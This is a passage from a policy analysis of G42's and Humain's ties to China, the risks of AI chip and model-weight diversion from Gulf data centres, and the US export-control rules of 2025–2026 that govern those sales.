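Moving the shares helped if Washington wanted the sale to keep American technology away from Chinese partners, because G42's own staff no longer had a reason to run an office in Shanghai or deal with Chinese companies as their investor. The move did nothing to stop Emirati money from supporting Chinese technology, if that was the aim. It also didn't reduce whatever interest Tahnoon, who decides what G42 does, has in good relations with Beijing.

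The known sums are small compared with the empire he oversees, which Bloomberg put at $1.5 trillion. The ByteDance stake was worth about $100 million, too little to give the company and its investor much influence over each other. The transfer is more troubling for what it suggests about how G42 treats its promises, because Xiao described a complete exit from China without saying who had taken over the assets.

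G42 may still have complied with the agreement. The terms were secret, so Bloomberg could not establish exactly what G42 had promised to do with its Chinese assets, and the people who complained cited the deal's spirit and US strategic goals. Washington has also become less strict about such connections. In January 2026 MGX, an Emirati state-linked fund, took 15 percent of TikTok's American business in a sale that required US government approval, according to the Senate Banking Democrats. An administration that accepted that sale is unlikely to object to a much smaller stake in TikTok's Chinese parent.

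### Who has checked G42's break with China

US officials have done most of the known checks on the Gulf AI companies' ties to China and have published very little of what they found. The table lists the judgements that have become public.

| Who | When | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Estevez, Commerce Department | 2023 | G42 was keeping its commitments |
| CIA station in Abu Dhabi | Late 2023 to mid-2024 | Some facts contradicted Xiao's promises, and G42 then dealt with the problems |
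| Pentagon officials | July 2024 | Doubted that G42 would separate entirely from China |
| Jacob Helberg, State Department | February 2026 | G42 had cut its Chinese ties, to the best of his knowledge |

The CIA's assessment is the most informative of these checks because the agency tested what G42 told Washington against other intelligence. The White House turned to the CIA after officials disagreed with Estevez's favourable view. The agency sent Jonny Gannon, an officer with more than 20 years of service, to run its station in Abu Dhabi and assess the company. Xiao promised him that Americans could visit G42's data centres and question its staff.

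Gannon soon became the Emiratis' channel for learning what Washington expected of them, according to The Jerusalem Post, which also draws on the Journal's investigation. When intelligence contradicted something Xiao had promised, Gannon informally told him or the Emirati authorities, and the problem soon disappeared. NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission* describes these messages as quiet hints.

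This is evidence that American intelligence could detect at least some breaches and that G42 responded when caught, but also that Xiao's first assurances were unreliable. The method also had a weakness, because a company that learns which of its Chinese links the CIA has found can either end them or hide them better, and in both cases it would look to Washington as if the problem had gone away. The public accounts don't show how often each happened.

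American officials disagreed at the time about how to interpret the results. Supporters of cooperation on the National Security Council generally distrusted the CIA's analysts and asked Gannon for his personal opinion instead. This suggests that the analysts were more sceptical than Gannon, who knew Tahnoon and Xiao. Gannon has since left the CIA and now helps American businesspeople in the UAE as a private consultant. His current work is a reason to want a second judgement from somebody without ties to either side, though it doesn't prove that his earlier one was wrong.

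Tahnoon agreed to an independent audit in June 2023, but nobody appears to have published its findings or even confirmed that an auditor finished the work. Microsoft gained a seat on G42's board and the right to audit how the company uses its technology, but Microsoft is also an investor with a large business in the UAE.

Helberg made the most recent statement, telling a congressional hearing that officials had done thorough due diligence, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. He was defending the administration's chip sales against Democratic criticism, and he qualified his statement with "to the best of his knowledge". Still, officials from two very different administrations have now accepted that G42 did most of what they asked, although outsiders cannot check how they reached that view.

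### Saudi Arabia's Chinese partners

Saudi Arabia has nothing like G42's history with China, mainly because Humain is so new. The older links belong to other parts of the Saudi state. In 2024 Prosperity7, a venture fund of the state oil company Aramco, joined a $400 million investment round for Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models. The investment made Prosperity7 the first known foreign backer of a major Chinese generative AI developer, according to Gulf News' *Aramco-owned Saudi fund joins $400 million financing for China AI firm Zhipu*.

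Prosperity7 was only a minority investor in the round, as Zawya notes, so the $400 million sometimes quoted as the Saudi contribution is the total from all investors. The round valued Zhipu at about $3 billion, so $400 million would have bought about 13 percent of the company, and Prosperity7's share must have been smaller.

The reported motive matters more than the amount. According to Asia Financial, a person close to the fund told the Financial Times that the Saudis wanted to prevent "Silicon Valley dominating this industry". One anonymous source is not enough to establish Saudi policy, but the aim is the opposite of Washington's. G42's ByteDance shares looked like an ordinary investment in a successful company, but the Saudi fund's investment, if the source is right, was meant to help a Chinese rival to OpenAI stay competitive.

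The investment is also linked to Humain, because in October 2025 Aramco agreed to become a "significant" minority shareholder in Humain and to contribute its AI assets and staff, according to Semafor's *Saudi Arabia’s HUMAIN sharpens AI playbook* (2025). Earlier that year Aramco had offered its data centres to DeepSeek, according to Techreport, which also mentions a Saudi proposal to keep Chinese and American chips in separate data centres. No official has confirmed the proposal. In mid-2025 Lawfare was still recommending that Washington make chip sales conditional on limits to Gulf investment in Chinese AI and chip companies, which suggests that Aramco had not yet faced the demand that G42 had faced.

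In October 2025, Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said the company had given American officials detailed guarantees, including one not to buy equipment from Huawei. "In our case, I will never do that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). Three weeks later, the Commerce Department approved chip sales to Humain.

Amin's promise covers one buyer, one Chinese supplier and one kind of product. Humain gave up little by making it, since the company was five months old and had no large Huawei system to remove. The promise does not bind Saudi ministries, telephone companies or Aramco, and Humain can still use Chinese models or work with other Chinese firms. Humain is not known to have broken the promise.

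### What changed in 2026

The Saudi state used much of that freedom during 2026. In June the technology arm of the National Housing Company signed partnership agreements with Huawei, Lenovo and ByteDance in Shenzhen, according to Arab News' *Saudi NHC Innovation signs AI, smart-city partnerships with Huawei, Lenovo and ByteDance* (2026). ByteDance is to help draw up AI plans, according to Chang's *Saudi Arabia signs construction, smart-city deals with Chinese firms as cooperation grows*. The same visit to China produced agreements worth $507 million, but that figure covers housing and construction, not the AI work.

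The communications minister, Abdullah Alswaha, also visited large technology firms in Shenzhen to discuss AI, cloud services and robotics, according to the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *Communications Minister Meets with Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). At a technology conference in Riyadh around the start of September, ByteDance's cloud business announced it would build its first physical infrastructure in the Middle East with the Saudi telephone company Mobily. *Chinese tech companies plant deeper roots in Saudi Arabia* (Warner, 2026) lists Tencent among the other Chinese investors there.

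A ByteDance cloud in Riyadh would compete with the American cloud companies that Washington hopes will serve the Gulf. ByteDance would probably not own the best American chips there, because the 2023 licence requirement also covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. It could use older chips, bring in Chinese ones or try to rent capacity from a Saudi owner of Nvidia chips. Renting would worry Washington most, and Humain is the obvious Saudi company to rent from.

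At the conference, Humain announced a new Arabic model, humain-m3, built on M3, a model from the Chinese developer MiniMax. It has 428 billion parameters, the numbers set during training, and was trained on more than a trillion additional tokens, or word fragments, of Arabic text. Humain says it averaged 89.37 percent on seven Arabic tests and beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3*. Middle East AI News reports that Humain commissioned the model in partnership with MiniMax and plans to let anyone download it.

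This breaks no known promise, and running the model does not in itself send Saudi data to China. But Humain worked with MiniMax directly instead of just downloading a free file, so a Chinese developer now has a business relationship with a company due to receive hundreds of thousands of American chips. If MiniMax's engineers use Humain's computers for later versions, American officials will need to know which chips those engineers can reach. Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) interprets the project as a sign that the kingdom is deepening its AI ties with China while pursuing American partnerships.

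G42 moved the other way. By February 2026 it was building a system that would let American officials monitor its computer clusters, and in September its executives were reportedly discussing the sale of a majority stake to American companies. Mohammed Soliman, who also works for the consultancy McLarty Associates, told Fortune (2026) that G42 and Humain both want to stay within the American AI ecosystem. Both companies' chips are plainly part of that ecosystem, but Humain's models no longer are.

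### A costly choice or a cosmetic one

One reading of this record is that the Gulf companies chose the American side and made sacrifices to do so. G42 removed working equipment, gave up the Chinese market and agreed to let a foreign government monitor its data centres. Emirati buyers also ignored Huawei's offer of chips in 2025. A company that only wanted to appear aligned with the United States would have been tempted to keep a second supplier in reserve.

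Sceptics answer that the companies gave up only the Chinese ties that inspectors could see. Tahnoon's group kept the Chinese investments after G42 gave them up, and Xiao's assurances were sometimes inaccurate. G42 also continued to follow Chinese AI closely. In June 2024 Xiao gave American officials a presentation on DeepSeek at Tahnoon's estate in Virginia and warned that its work could threaten American leadership unless they cooperated with G42. Several officials thought he was exaggerating until DeepSeek's success shocked Silicon Valley seven months later. But knowing DeepSeek's work well does not mean that G42 helped it, and in this case the knowledge was useful to Washington.

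The evidence favours the view that G42 really removed its Chinese hardware. Data-centre equipment is hard to hide from inspectors and expensive to put back, and American officials had strong reasons to look for it. The sceptics are right about the investments, because the same man controlled the assets before and after the divestment. The most important question is whether people at G42 still share technical knowledge with former Chinese partners, and very little is known about it. The missile allegation concerns this kind of exchange, which removing Huawei's servers would not prevent.

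Neither reading fits Saudi Arabia well. Humain gave up almost nothing, and ministers and companies openly announce the Saudi state's Chinese partnerships at conferences. Saudi Arabia seems to be offering the United States a narrower bargain than the UAE did, in which it buys American chips and stays free to choose Chinese firms for everything else. American officials who want more than that cannot rely on Amin's promise about Huawei to get it.

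## Can chips and models in the Gulf be kept from China?

G42 and Humain may fully intend to keep American technology away from China and still fail. This could happen in three quite different ways, which people in this debate tend to group together as "diversion". Smugglers could take chips to China, a Chinese company could use the chips over a network, or a spy could copy a model's weights, the file of numbers that holds what the model learned in training.

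| | Smuggled chips | Remote access | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could do it | Resellers, shippers, corrupt staff | A Chinese company, its foreign subsidiary or a front company | An intelligence service, criminal hackers, an insider |
| How anyone would notice | Machines are missing from a count or stop responding | Customer checks, payments, unusual workloads | Logs of unusual access or traffic, and possibly never |
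| Is a Gulf site riskier than an American one? | Yes for small buyers, only slightly for a giant cluster | Yes, mainly because US legal reach is weaker | Probably, because the host government is one more possible thief |

### Smuggled chips

Smugglers get AI chips into China in large numbers. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips to China and elsewhere, which is a little over 5,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024. Their middle estimate of 140,000 is four times the number that G42 won approval for in November 2025, but the wide range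 makes that estimate very uncertain.

The Texas chips left from the United States, so the problem is not unique to the Gulf. But in an August 2026 letter, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, called the UAE a leading transshipment hub for controlled technology bound for China and the Middle East (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She added that the UAE, unlike every other country in group A:5, belongs to none of the international groups in which supplier states coordinate export controls.

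Career Commerce Department staff had warned against the July 2026 rule that freed G42 and others from chip licences, according to Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access*, which cites three former officials and two other people. One insider called the UAE the main diversion point for sensitive American technology in the Middle East "by orders of magnitude". In the Federal Register, the administration describes the UAE as a regional leader in trade controls but acknowledges that illicit buyers might exploit the country's ports and airports.

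This reputation comes from the transit trade, in which trading companies buy goods and ship them on. Taking chips from a large AI data centre is much harder. Nvidia sells its best chips in liquid-cooled cabinets that each hold 72 and weigh more than a tonne, so 35,000 chips fill nearly 500 cabinets. A thief would have to disconnect the cabinets, get them past the guards and find a buyer with the power and cooling to run them. The customer using them would also notice when they stopped responding.

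Small losses are harder to see from outside. At two kilowatts a chip, removing 1,000 chips would cut the power use of a 200 MW site by 1 percent. That drop could easily go unnoticed in satellite images or electricity meter readings, so someone has to count the machines. Chips are also easier to divert before installation and after retirement, when they are in crates. The July exemption depends only on who finally receives and uses the chips, so a trading company that BIS has not approved can still handle a shipment on the way.

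Warren's letter mentions no case of chips leaving a large Gulf data centre, though she had every reason to cite one. The American Security Project's *The United States’ Precarious AI Strategy in the Middle East* refers to reports that G42 passed American semiconductors to China in or before 2022, but the Financial Times investigation of that episode did not identify the technology as American. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because G42 has had few chips that could have reached China. It had received just a "first batch" before July 2026, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

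### Chinese subsidiaries and remote customers

A Chinese company could get the chips without smuggling if its Dubai subsidiary were allowed to buy them. Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence for sales to such subsidiaries, wherever they are. But in January 2025 it moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into the AI Diffusion Rule. When it shelved that rule in May, exporters had trouble telling whether the older requirement still applied.

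BIS answered them a year later, on 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It said that the requirement had never lapsed and that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence even in a country where other buyers do not. In June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the requirement also covers servers and other products containing the chips.

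NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* noted that it is unclear how many chips Chinese firms bought abroad during that year. The guidance lets genuine data-centre operators keep using and servicing the chips they have, so it did not recover them. It also directed exporters to the procedure for reporting their own violations, which may be a sign that BIS will look into past sales, according to the law-firm analysis in Mondaq (2026).

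The guidance also covers only exports, and a company that rents chips does not import anything. It sends its data and programs to the data centre and gets the results back. The operator may know the customer only by the name on the contract, which could belong to a front company. American sites have this weakness too. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out that even American cloud companies have limited visibility into what their customers do with the chips. In the Gulf, Washington also cannot simply order an Emirati or Saudi company to hand over its customer records.

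Renting could give China far more computing power than a typical smuggling ring. A tenth of a cluster like Stargate UAE's first phase would provide about 25,000 H100 equivalents, nearly five times as many as in the Texas case and about 3 percent of Huawei's production for 2026. But an operator that discovers who the customer is can cut off access the same day, while smuggled chips stay in China until they wear out.

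There is also a respectable case for letting Chinese companies rent some capacity. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted Washington to stop these companies from using exported chips to train advanced models or do military and intelligence work, but they opposed a ban on all access. They argued that the United States benefits when Chinese customers depend on foreign clouds, and that shutting them out would split the internet further. But a partial ban is harder to enforce, because the operator must know what each customer is doing as well as who it is.

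Until July 2026, the restrictions on Chinese remote access in the UAE were conditions of individual export licences. Just Security's article argues that the new rule ended these restrictions by removing the need for a licence. That seems right for the companies that BIS approved, although under the Federal Register text they are still subject to separate controls on forbidden uses and users. BIS's November 2026 rule directly restricted large-scale renting of computing power by Chinese companies. This should have closed most of the legal gap, but enforcing the rule still depends on the operator recognising a Chinese customer.

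Saudi Arabia differs from the UAE because Humain still needs licences. The Commerce Department made the November 2025 approvals for both G42 and Humain depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Bloomberg Government's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). Washington can keep attaching such conditions to each new Saudi purchase, so it has more legal control over Humain's customers than over G42's. This is fortunate because, of the two companies, Humain is the one working with MiniMax.

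### Stolen models

Model weights are much easier to move than chips. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of humain-m3 takes up about 430 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Only records of who read the file or how much data left the building might. The thief gets a trained model without paying to train it, but still needs a lot of chips to run it for many users.

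Sella Nevo and colleagues, in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), listed 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to breaking in over a network. They defined five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand the most capable intelligence services, and judged that AI companies could not reach it soon without government help. Chinese hackers can attack data centres in Texas and Abu Dhabi over the same networks, so much of this risk is not specific to the Gulf.

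A Gulf site adds another copy of the model, another set of employees and a host government with physical access to the building. That government, and not just China, could steal the model. Emirati intelligence had the skill and the will to spy on Americans through DarkMatter, and a government that wanted its own frontier model might be tempted to steal one. It might or might not then share the copy with Beijing.

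Some valuable model weights are probably in the UAE already, because a model has to be loaded onto the chips that run it. By November 2025, Microsoft was using its chips in the UAE to offer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the company statement in UAE Preferred's *Microsoft Announces $15.2 Billion Investment in the UAE* (2025). In July 2024, senior House Republicans had asked the Biden administration for an intelligence assessment of Microsoft's investment in G42 before the deal reached a second phase, which The Japan Times (2024) described as involving restricted chips and model weights.

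The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of some closed models' weights, but BIS never enforced it, so American companies largely decide which models to send to Abu Dhabi. Keeping their newest models in the United States would be the surest protection, but it would make the campus much less useful, since a frontier model can't be trained there without its weights being there.

### The safeguards and who checks them

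The oldest special arrangement for G42 is the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which accompanied Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in the company in April 2024. Despite its name, the agreement is between Microsoft and G42, which wrote it in close consultation with the US and UAE governments, according to Microsoft (2024). It binds both companies to standards for cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and customer identity checks.

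Microsoft executives said the safeguards would prevent Chinese entities from using its technology to train AI systems. But Microsoft and G42 had not published the safeguards, and some lawmakers doubted they were adequate, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024). Microsoft later said it had consulted members of both parties in Congress and adapted the agreement to their suggestions. Outsiders still can't tell what penalty G42 would face for a breach, or whether the terms cover chips it runs for customers other than Microsoft.

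Microsoft and G42 do most of the routine checking themselves. Their joint compliance committee meets quarterly and their staff review progress weekly, with oversight from both governments, according to Microsoft's *Another important step in advancing responsible AI to serve the world* (2024). G42 also refuses to do business with anyone on the Consolidated Screening List, the US government's combined list of sanctioned and restricted parties. That excludes Huawei, but it would not by itself exclude a Chinese AI company that is not on the list.

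G42 protects its regulated American chips with a set of security controls it calls the Regulated Technology Environment, which it developed under the guidance of the US and UAE governments. According to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025), G42 locks down the data centres, uses only Western hardware, screens workers, visitors and customers, and does not let Chinese nationals work there. It keeps the computing network physically separate from the cameras and cooling systems so that an intruder cannot get in through them. Monitoring software records activity throughout the site and could show, for example, that a customer had begun training an unusually large model.

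These are sensible precautions against all three risks. They sound close to the security level Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy recommended in 2025, which the US government requires of contractors handling its unclassified data. That level should stop ordinary criminals and careless employees. But it is far below RAND's highest level, and a frontier model is a target for the world's best intelligence services.

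The evidence that the precautions work comes mainly from parties with an interest in the deal. G42 says the environment follows the principles of a US government catalogue of security controls, which is a weaker claim than certification by an outside auditor. G42 (2025) describes it as "approved under" Commerce Department and BIS guidelines but doesn't name an inspector. After the two governments met in March 2026, the US State Department said in a statement reposted by UAE Preferred that the environment was already operating and that both sides regarded it as a gold standard. That endorsement carries some weight because American officials could examine the site, but the statement gave no test results.

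The newest safeguard is the "common operating picture", a monitoring system that would show American officials where G42's chips are and who is using them. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, told a House committee in February 2026 that the system would give policymakers "total transparency and assurance" against improper access to G42's clusters. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI* (Combs, 2026) reports that he also called it a voluntary pilot.

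The system Helberg described was still a plan. G42 had just announced its "intent to develop" it, and after the March meeting the State Department said only that G42 and its US partners were exploring it, as Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) also noted. The UAE Embassy has since described a pilot that uses cryptography to track every token the cluster processes, along with continuous automated checks on users.

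If it works as described, the system should make missing chips and unauthorised users much easier to detect. It would help less against an approved customer that is secretly working for a Chinese company, because a record of the tokens processed does not show who ultimately benefits from them. It also might not reveal that someone had copied a model's weights. American officials would also need a way to check the data, since G42 runs the machines that produce it.

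The July rule made these controls more dependent on G42's goodwill. G42 presents the Regulated Technology Environment as a way to meet its licence obligations, but it no longer needs a licence for new chips. It still has a strong reason to keep the controls, because its exemption expires in April 2027 unless BIS extends it. The UAE's ministries and armed forces can now buy chips without a licence too, and the Regulated Technology Environment does not cover their computers.

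### Does help in a war show that a data centre is secure?

BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's support for US national security interests, including in the Iran war, as a reason for the July upgrade. Michael Sobolik, of the conservative Hudson Institute, objected that the UAE had been a great partner over Iran, but this did not mean it had "demonstrated the capability to keep a data center secure". The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* quotes the remark, which he made to The Wall Street Journal.

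Sobolik is right that a government's willingness to risk Iranian missiles for the United States does not show that it can keep chips and models from China. Catching front companies and hackers takes technical skill and constant attention. The war is also poor evidence of how the UAE will treat China, since Iran is the UAE's enemy and China is one of its largest trading partners.

Officials have mostly replied by citing Emirati commitments. When Trump and the UAE's president unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus in May 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of "strong security guarantees" against diversion, according to The National's *Trump AI diplomacy* (2025). His department again cited the UAE's commitment to prevent misuse when it defended the July rule. Helberg pointed more to past conduct, telling Congress that the UAE had worked to address American concerns about particular transactions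 involving China. He added that such concerns arise with most US partners, including Canada.

Talal Al Kaissi of Core42 called criticism of the rule inaccurate and argued that the rule would strengthen AI security, Combs reported in July. That is plausible if G42 builds the monitoring it has promised and other countries copy it. But the rule does not require G42 to build anything, and Just Security's article found no new Emirati security commitments in return for the rule.

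The UAE Embassy points to the country's track record, citing GlobalFoundries, the Emirati-owned company that makes classified chips for the US military, and the UAE's civilian nuclear programme, which operates under a 2009 agreement with Washington. GlobalFoundries makes those chips in New York and Vermont, under American law, so its record is weak evidence of security in Abu Dhabi. The nuclear programme is a better precedent because it involves sensitive technology on Emirati soil, but reactor fuel is much easier to track than a file that anyone with access can copy.

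Two House Democrats, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, asked the Commerce Department what changes in Emirati conduct had led it to conclude the UAE no longer posed a diversion risk. They also requested the text of any agreement with the UAE on diversion, according to Kamlager-Dove's office. A published agreement with obligations and penalties would be a better answer to Sobolik than more praise for the UAE's help in the war, and the results of an independent security test would be better still.

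### BIS's capacity to enforce the rules

Much of the checking falls to BIS, a small agency with worldwide responsibilities. American Security Project reports that BIS laid off staff in 2025 and lost $20 million of its budget, and that the Commerce Department asked Congress to raise the budget from $171 million to $303 million for fiscal 2026. The requested $303 million is less than 1 percent of Epoch AI's cost estimate for Stargate UAE's first gigawatt.

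David Peters, the head of export enforcement at BIS, told a House hearing in February 2026 that stopping Nvidia chip smuggling is difficult and requires more resources, according to Govly's *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026). Days after the July rule came out, The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) reported that the agency's chief considered enforcement understaffed.

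The July rule reduces BIS's paperwork only slightly. The agency expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year, a saving it puts at 25 hours of applicants' time and $950. Without those applications, BIS can't question the buyer or set conditions before the chips leave. It must instead find violations afterwards, which requires inspectors on site and analysts who can trace the real owner of a company renting chips. BIS has export control officers in the UAE, but they must also monitor the country's entire trade in sensitive American goods.

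## What leverage chip exports give Washington

BIS can inspect only a little of what happens inside Gulf data centres, so much of its influence there depends on G42 and Humain wanting to buy more chips. Washington has leverage over both companies because it can threaten to withhold chips that they need and can't soon replace. The Biden administration built its policy on this leverage. According to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, the administration assumed that foreign governments would accept burdensome procedures to get superior American technology, and that licence conditions could draw "swing states" such as the UAE away from China.

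The Gulf's AI plans need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, and only American companies can supply that many. The sales need the US government's permission, which it can refuse, delay or let lapse. Even a buyer with a full data centre will need replacements, because chips last only three to five years.

### How quickly a cut-off would hurt

If Washington refuses to sell chips to a buyer, the buyer's stock stops growing at once but shrinks only as fast as its existing chips wear out. For example, a company that buys 25,000 chips every year, each lasting four years, has a stock of 100,000. If Washington cut it off, it would have 75,000 chips left after one year, 50,000 after two, and none after four. In general, if chips last L years and their ages are evenly spread, the share left after t years is 1 − t/L.

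| Working life of a chip | Left after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 4 years | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 5 years | 80% | 60% | 40% |

The company would lose computing power more slowly than it lost chips, because the oldest chips are the weakest. If each year's chips were one and a half times as powerful as the previous year's, the company whose chips last four years would still have 88 percent of its computing power after one year and 69 percent after two.

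Nearly all of the Gulf's chips are new or still to arrive. If sales stopped in April 2027, the chips in the first phase of Stargate UAE could run until about 2030, assuming a four-year life, so for some years the UAE would lose almost nothing it already had.

An owner that kept all its chips but could buy no more would fall behind as other sites grew. If the largest AI site keeps doubling its computing power every seven months, the owner's computing power relative to that site would fall to 30 percent of its starting level after one year and 9 percent after two.

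How quickly a chip cutoff would hurt therefore depends on what the buyer wants to do. A ministry that uses AI to answer citizens' questions could manage for years on the chips it has. A company that wants to train frontier models would fall behind within months, and a half-empty campus would start losing money even sooner. Four fifths of Stargate UAE's first gigawatt has no chips yet, so Washington has strong leverage over the project now. Once the campus is full, that leverage will depend on the need to replace old chips, and a cutoff will take longer to have an effect.

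A threat to stop sales is also a poor tool in an emergency. If American officials discovered that a Chinese company was training a model on G42's cluster, refusing the next shipment would not interrupt the training. G42 itself would have to cut off the customer. A ban on spare parts and repairs would work faster than a ban on new chips, but would still take months to disable much of a large cluster.

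### The approvals of November 2025

On 19 November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised the Gulf companies G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. These were the companies' first large permissions to own advanced chips. Varma reports in *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports* that even Microsoft had to meet what its president, Brad Smith, called "very strict conditions" for its own approvals.

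The word "equivalent" means that the November approvals limit total computing power, whereas the reported Emirati quota limits the number of chips. A company that bought better chips under the approvals could therefore buy fewer of them.

The exports were also small compared with what the companies wanted. G42 received about a third of the 100,000 chips a year it had sought, according to Just Security, and Humain received about 6 percent of the chips in its three-year plan. Washington held back most of what it had to offer for later negotiations.

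The Commerce Department did not publish the security and reporting requirements it set in return for the approvals. It said BIS was still "engaging with the companies" about them, so some details may have been unsettled when it announced the approvals. It also promised to monitor compliance continuously. According to Just Security, the department reportedly approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would continue to match in the United States what it built in the UAE.

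The chips then arrived slowly. Humain received at least some in December 2025, but the Emirati ambassador did not confirm a first delivery to the UAE until May 2026, six months after the approval. In a system of individual licences, officials can use delay as pressure, holding up a shipment while they ask for something more, without announcing a refusal or accusing anyone of a breach.

In March 2026, the United States was still making the UAE's access to chips conditional on security compliance. After officials from the two countries met, the State Department promised continued access "with demonstrable security compliance", Bloomberg Government reported. Less than four months later, BIS removed the licence requirement that had let it demand such compliance from G42 before each sale.

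### What the July 2026 rule permits

BIS's rule took effect on 10 July 2026 and appeared in the Federal Register four days later. The rule moved the UAE from Country Group D:4 to A:5, partly in recognition of its help in the Iran war. It also removed the UAE from D:3, the group for countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons.

Membership of A:5 does not by itself free an Emirati buyer from chip licences. BIS wrote a special exception for the UAE, under which a sale needs no licence only if the final recipient and every end user are on a new list of approved entities. The list has three parts:

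| Approved entities | Advanced chips without a licence | Easier access to other sensitive goods | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |

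The other sensitive goods include some military items, satellites and equipment for nuclear power. Approved buyers can get them without individual licences under a standing permission called Strategic Trade Authorization, which requires assurances and records.

Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence for advanced chips, including private banks, property developers and universities outside the government. State-owned corporations need one too, because BIS expressly left them out of its approval of government agencies. Cisco, an American partner in Stargate UAE, is also not on the approved list. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investor, must apply, although BIS wrote that it "intends to favorably review" applications involving the company. Existing bans on dangerous users and uses still apply to approved buyers.

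Many reports missed these limits. AFP's *US eases export controls on UAE* (2026) described the change as removing barriers to sales of advanced chips and military items to the country. The Italian newspaper Il Foglio ran an English headline saying that Trump had lifted the ban on chip exports to the UAE. Two law firms corrected such accounts for their clients. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* explains that the rule widens licensing exceptions but does not abolish licensing, and Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* also warns readers about the headlines.

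Although the correction is right about the law, it makes less difference in practice than it might seem to. The list is short, but the buyers on it were going to buy most of the chips. BIS set no limit on how many they can buy, so G42, which had permission for 35,000 in November, could buy several hundred thousand if Nvidia would sell them.

The list can also grow quickly, because a company in the UAE can ask BIS to add it and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The rule gives the Defense Department no formal role in that decision, though defense officials doubted in 2024 that G42 would separate completely from China.

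CFIUS, a US government committee, reviews foreign investments in American companies that make sensitive technology, and some investors must notify it in advance. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) explains that the export rule could also exempt the UAE government from some of these filings, though probably not G42 or Core42.

### What the UAE promised in return

The main Emirati commitment in the BIS press release announcing the rule was a reaffirmed promise to make "matching investments" in American AI infrastructure. Epoch estimates that Stargate UAE's first gigawatt will cost $37.9 billion. At that rate, fully matching the 200 MW now nearing operation would require about $7.6 billion.

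That would be a useful sum, but it is hard to tell what would count towards it. BIS did not give an amount or a deadline, and the rule contains no matching requirement. If the UAE invested too little, G42 would not automatically lose its access to chips. The UAE's July promise also repeated one it had already made in the May 2025 framework.

In the Federal Register, BIS values the UAE's foreign direct investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion, but that presumably refers to the ten-year pledge, most of which the UAE cannot have spent yet. The Emirati trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, said in July that the investment was ahead of schedule, according to TNW. An annual list of projects and payments would let outsiders check his claim.

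### G42's deadline and the plan for American owners

The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect. BIS explains in its introduction to the rule that if the two firms "fail to become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply again to keep their status. Under the binding text, which is stricter, the approval lapses on that date unless BIS issues a further notice. That text doesn't mention nationality, so BIS would apparently still have to act even if G42 became American in time. Some legal summaries give a different date. *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026), for example, gives 10 April.

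The rule does not define what it means for G42 to become a US company, as Morgan Lewis notes, so nobody outside the negotiations knows what G42 has to do. It could mean registering a parent company in Delaware, moving the headquarters or selling most of the shares to Americans. G42 could register a parent company in a few days without changing who makes its decisions, but selling most of the shares would be a major transaction for a company that Sheikh Tahnoon controls.

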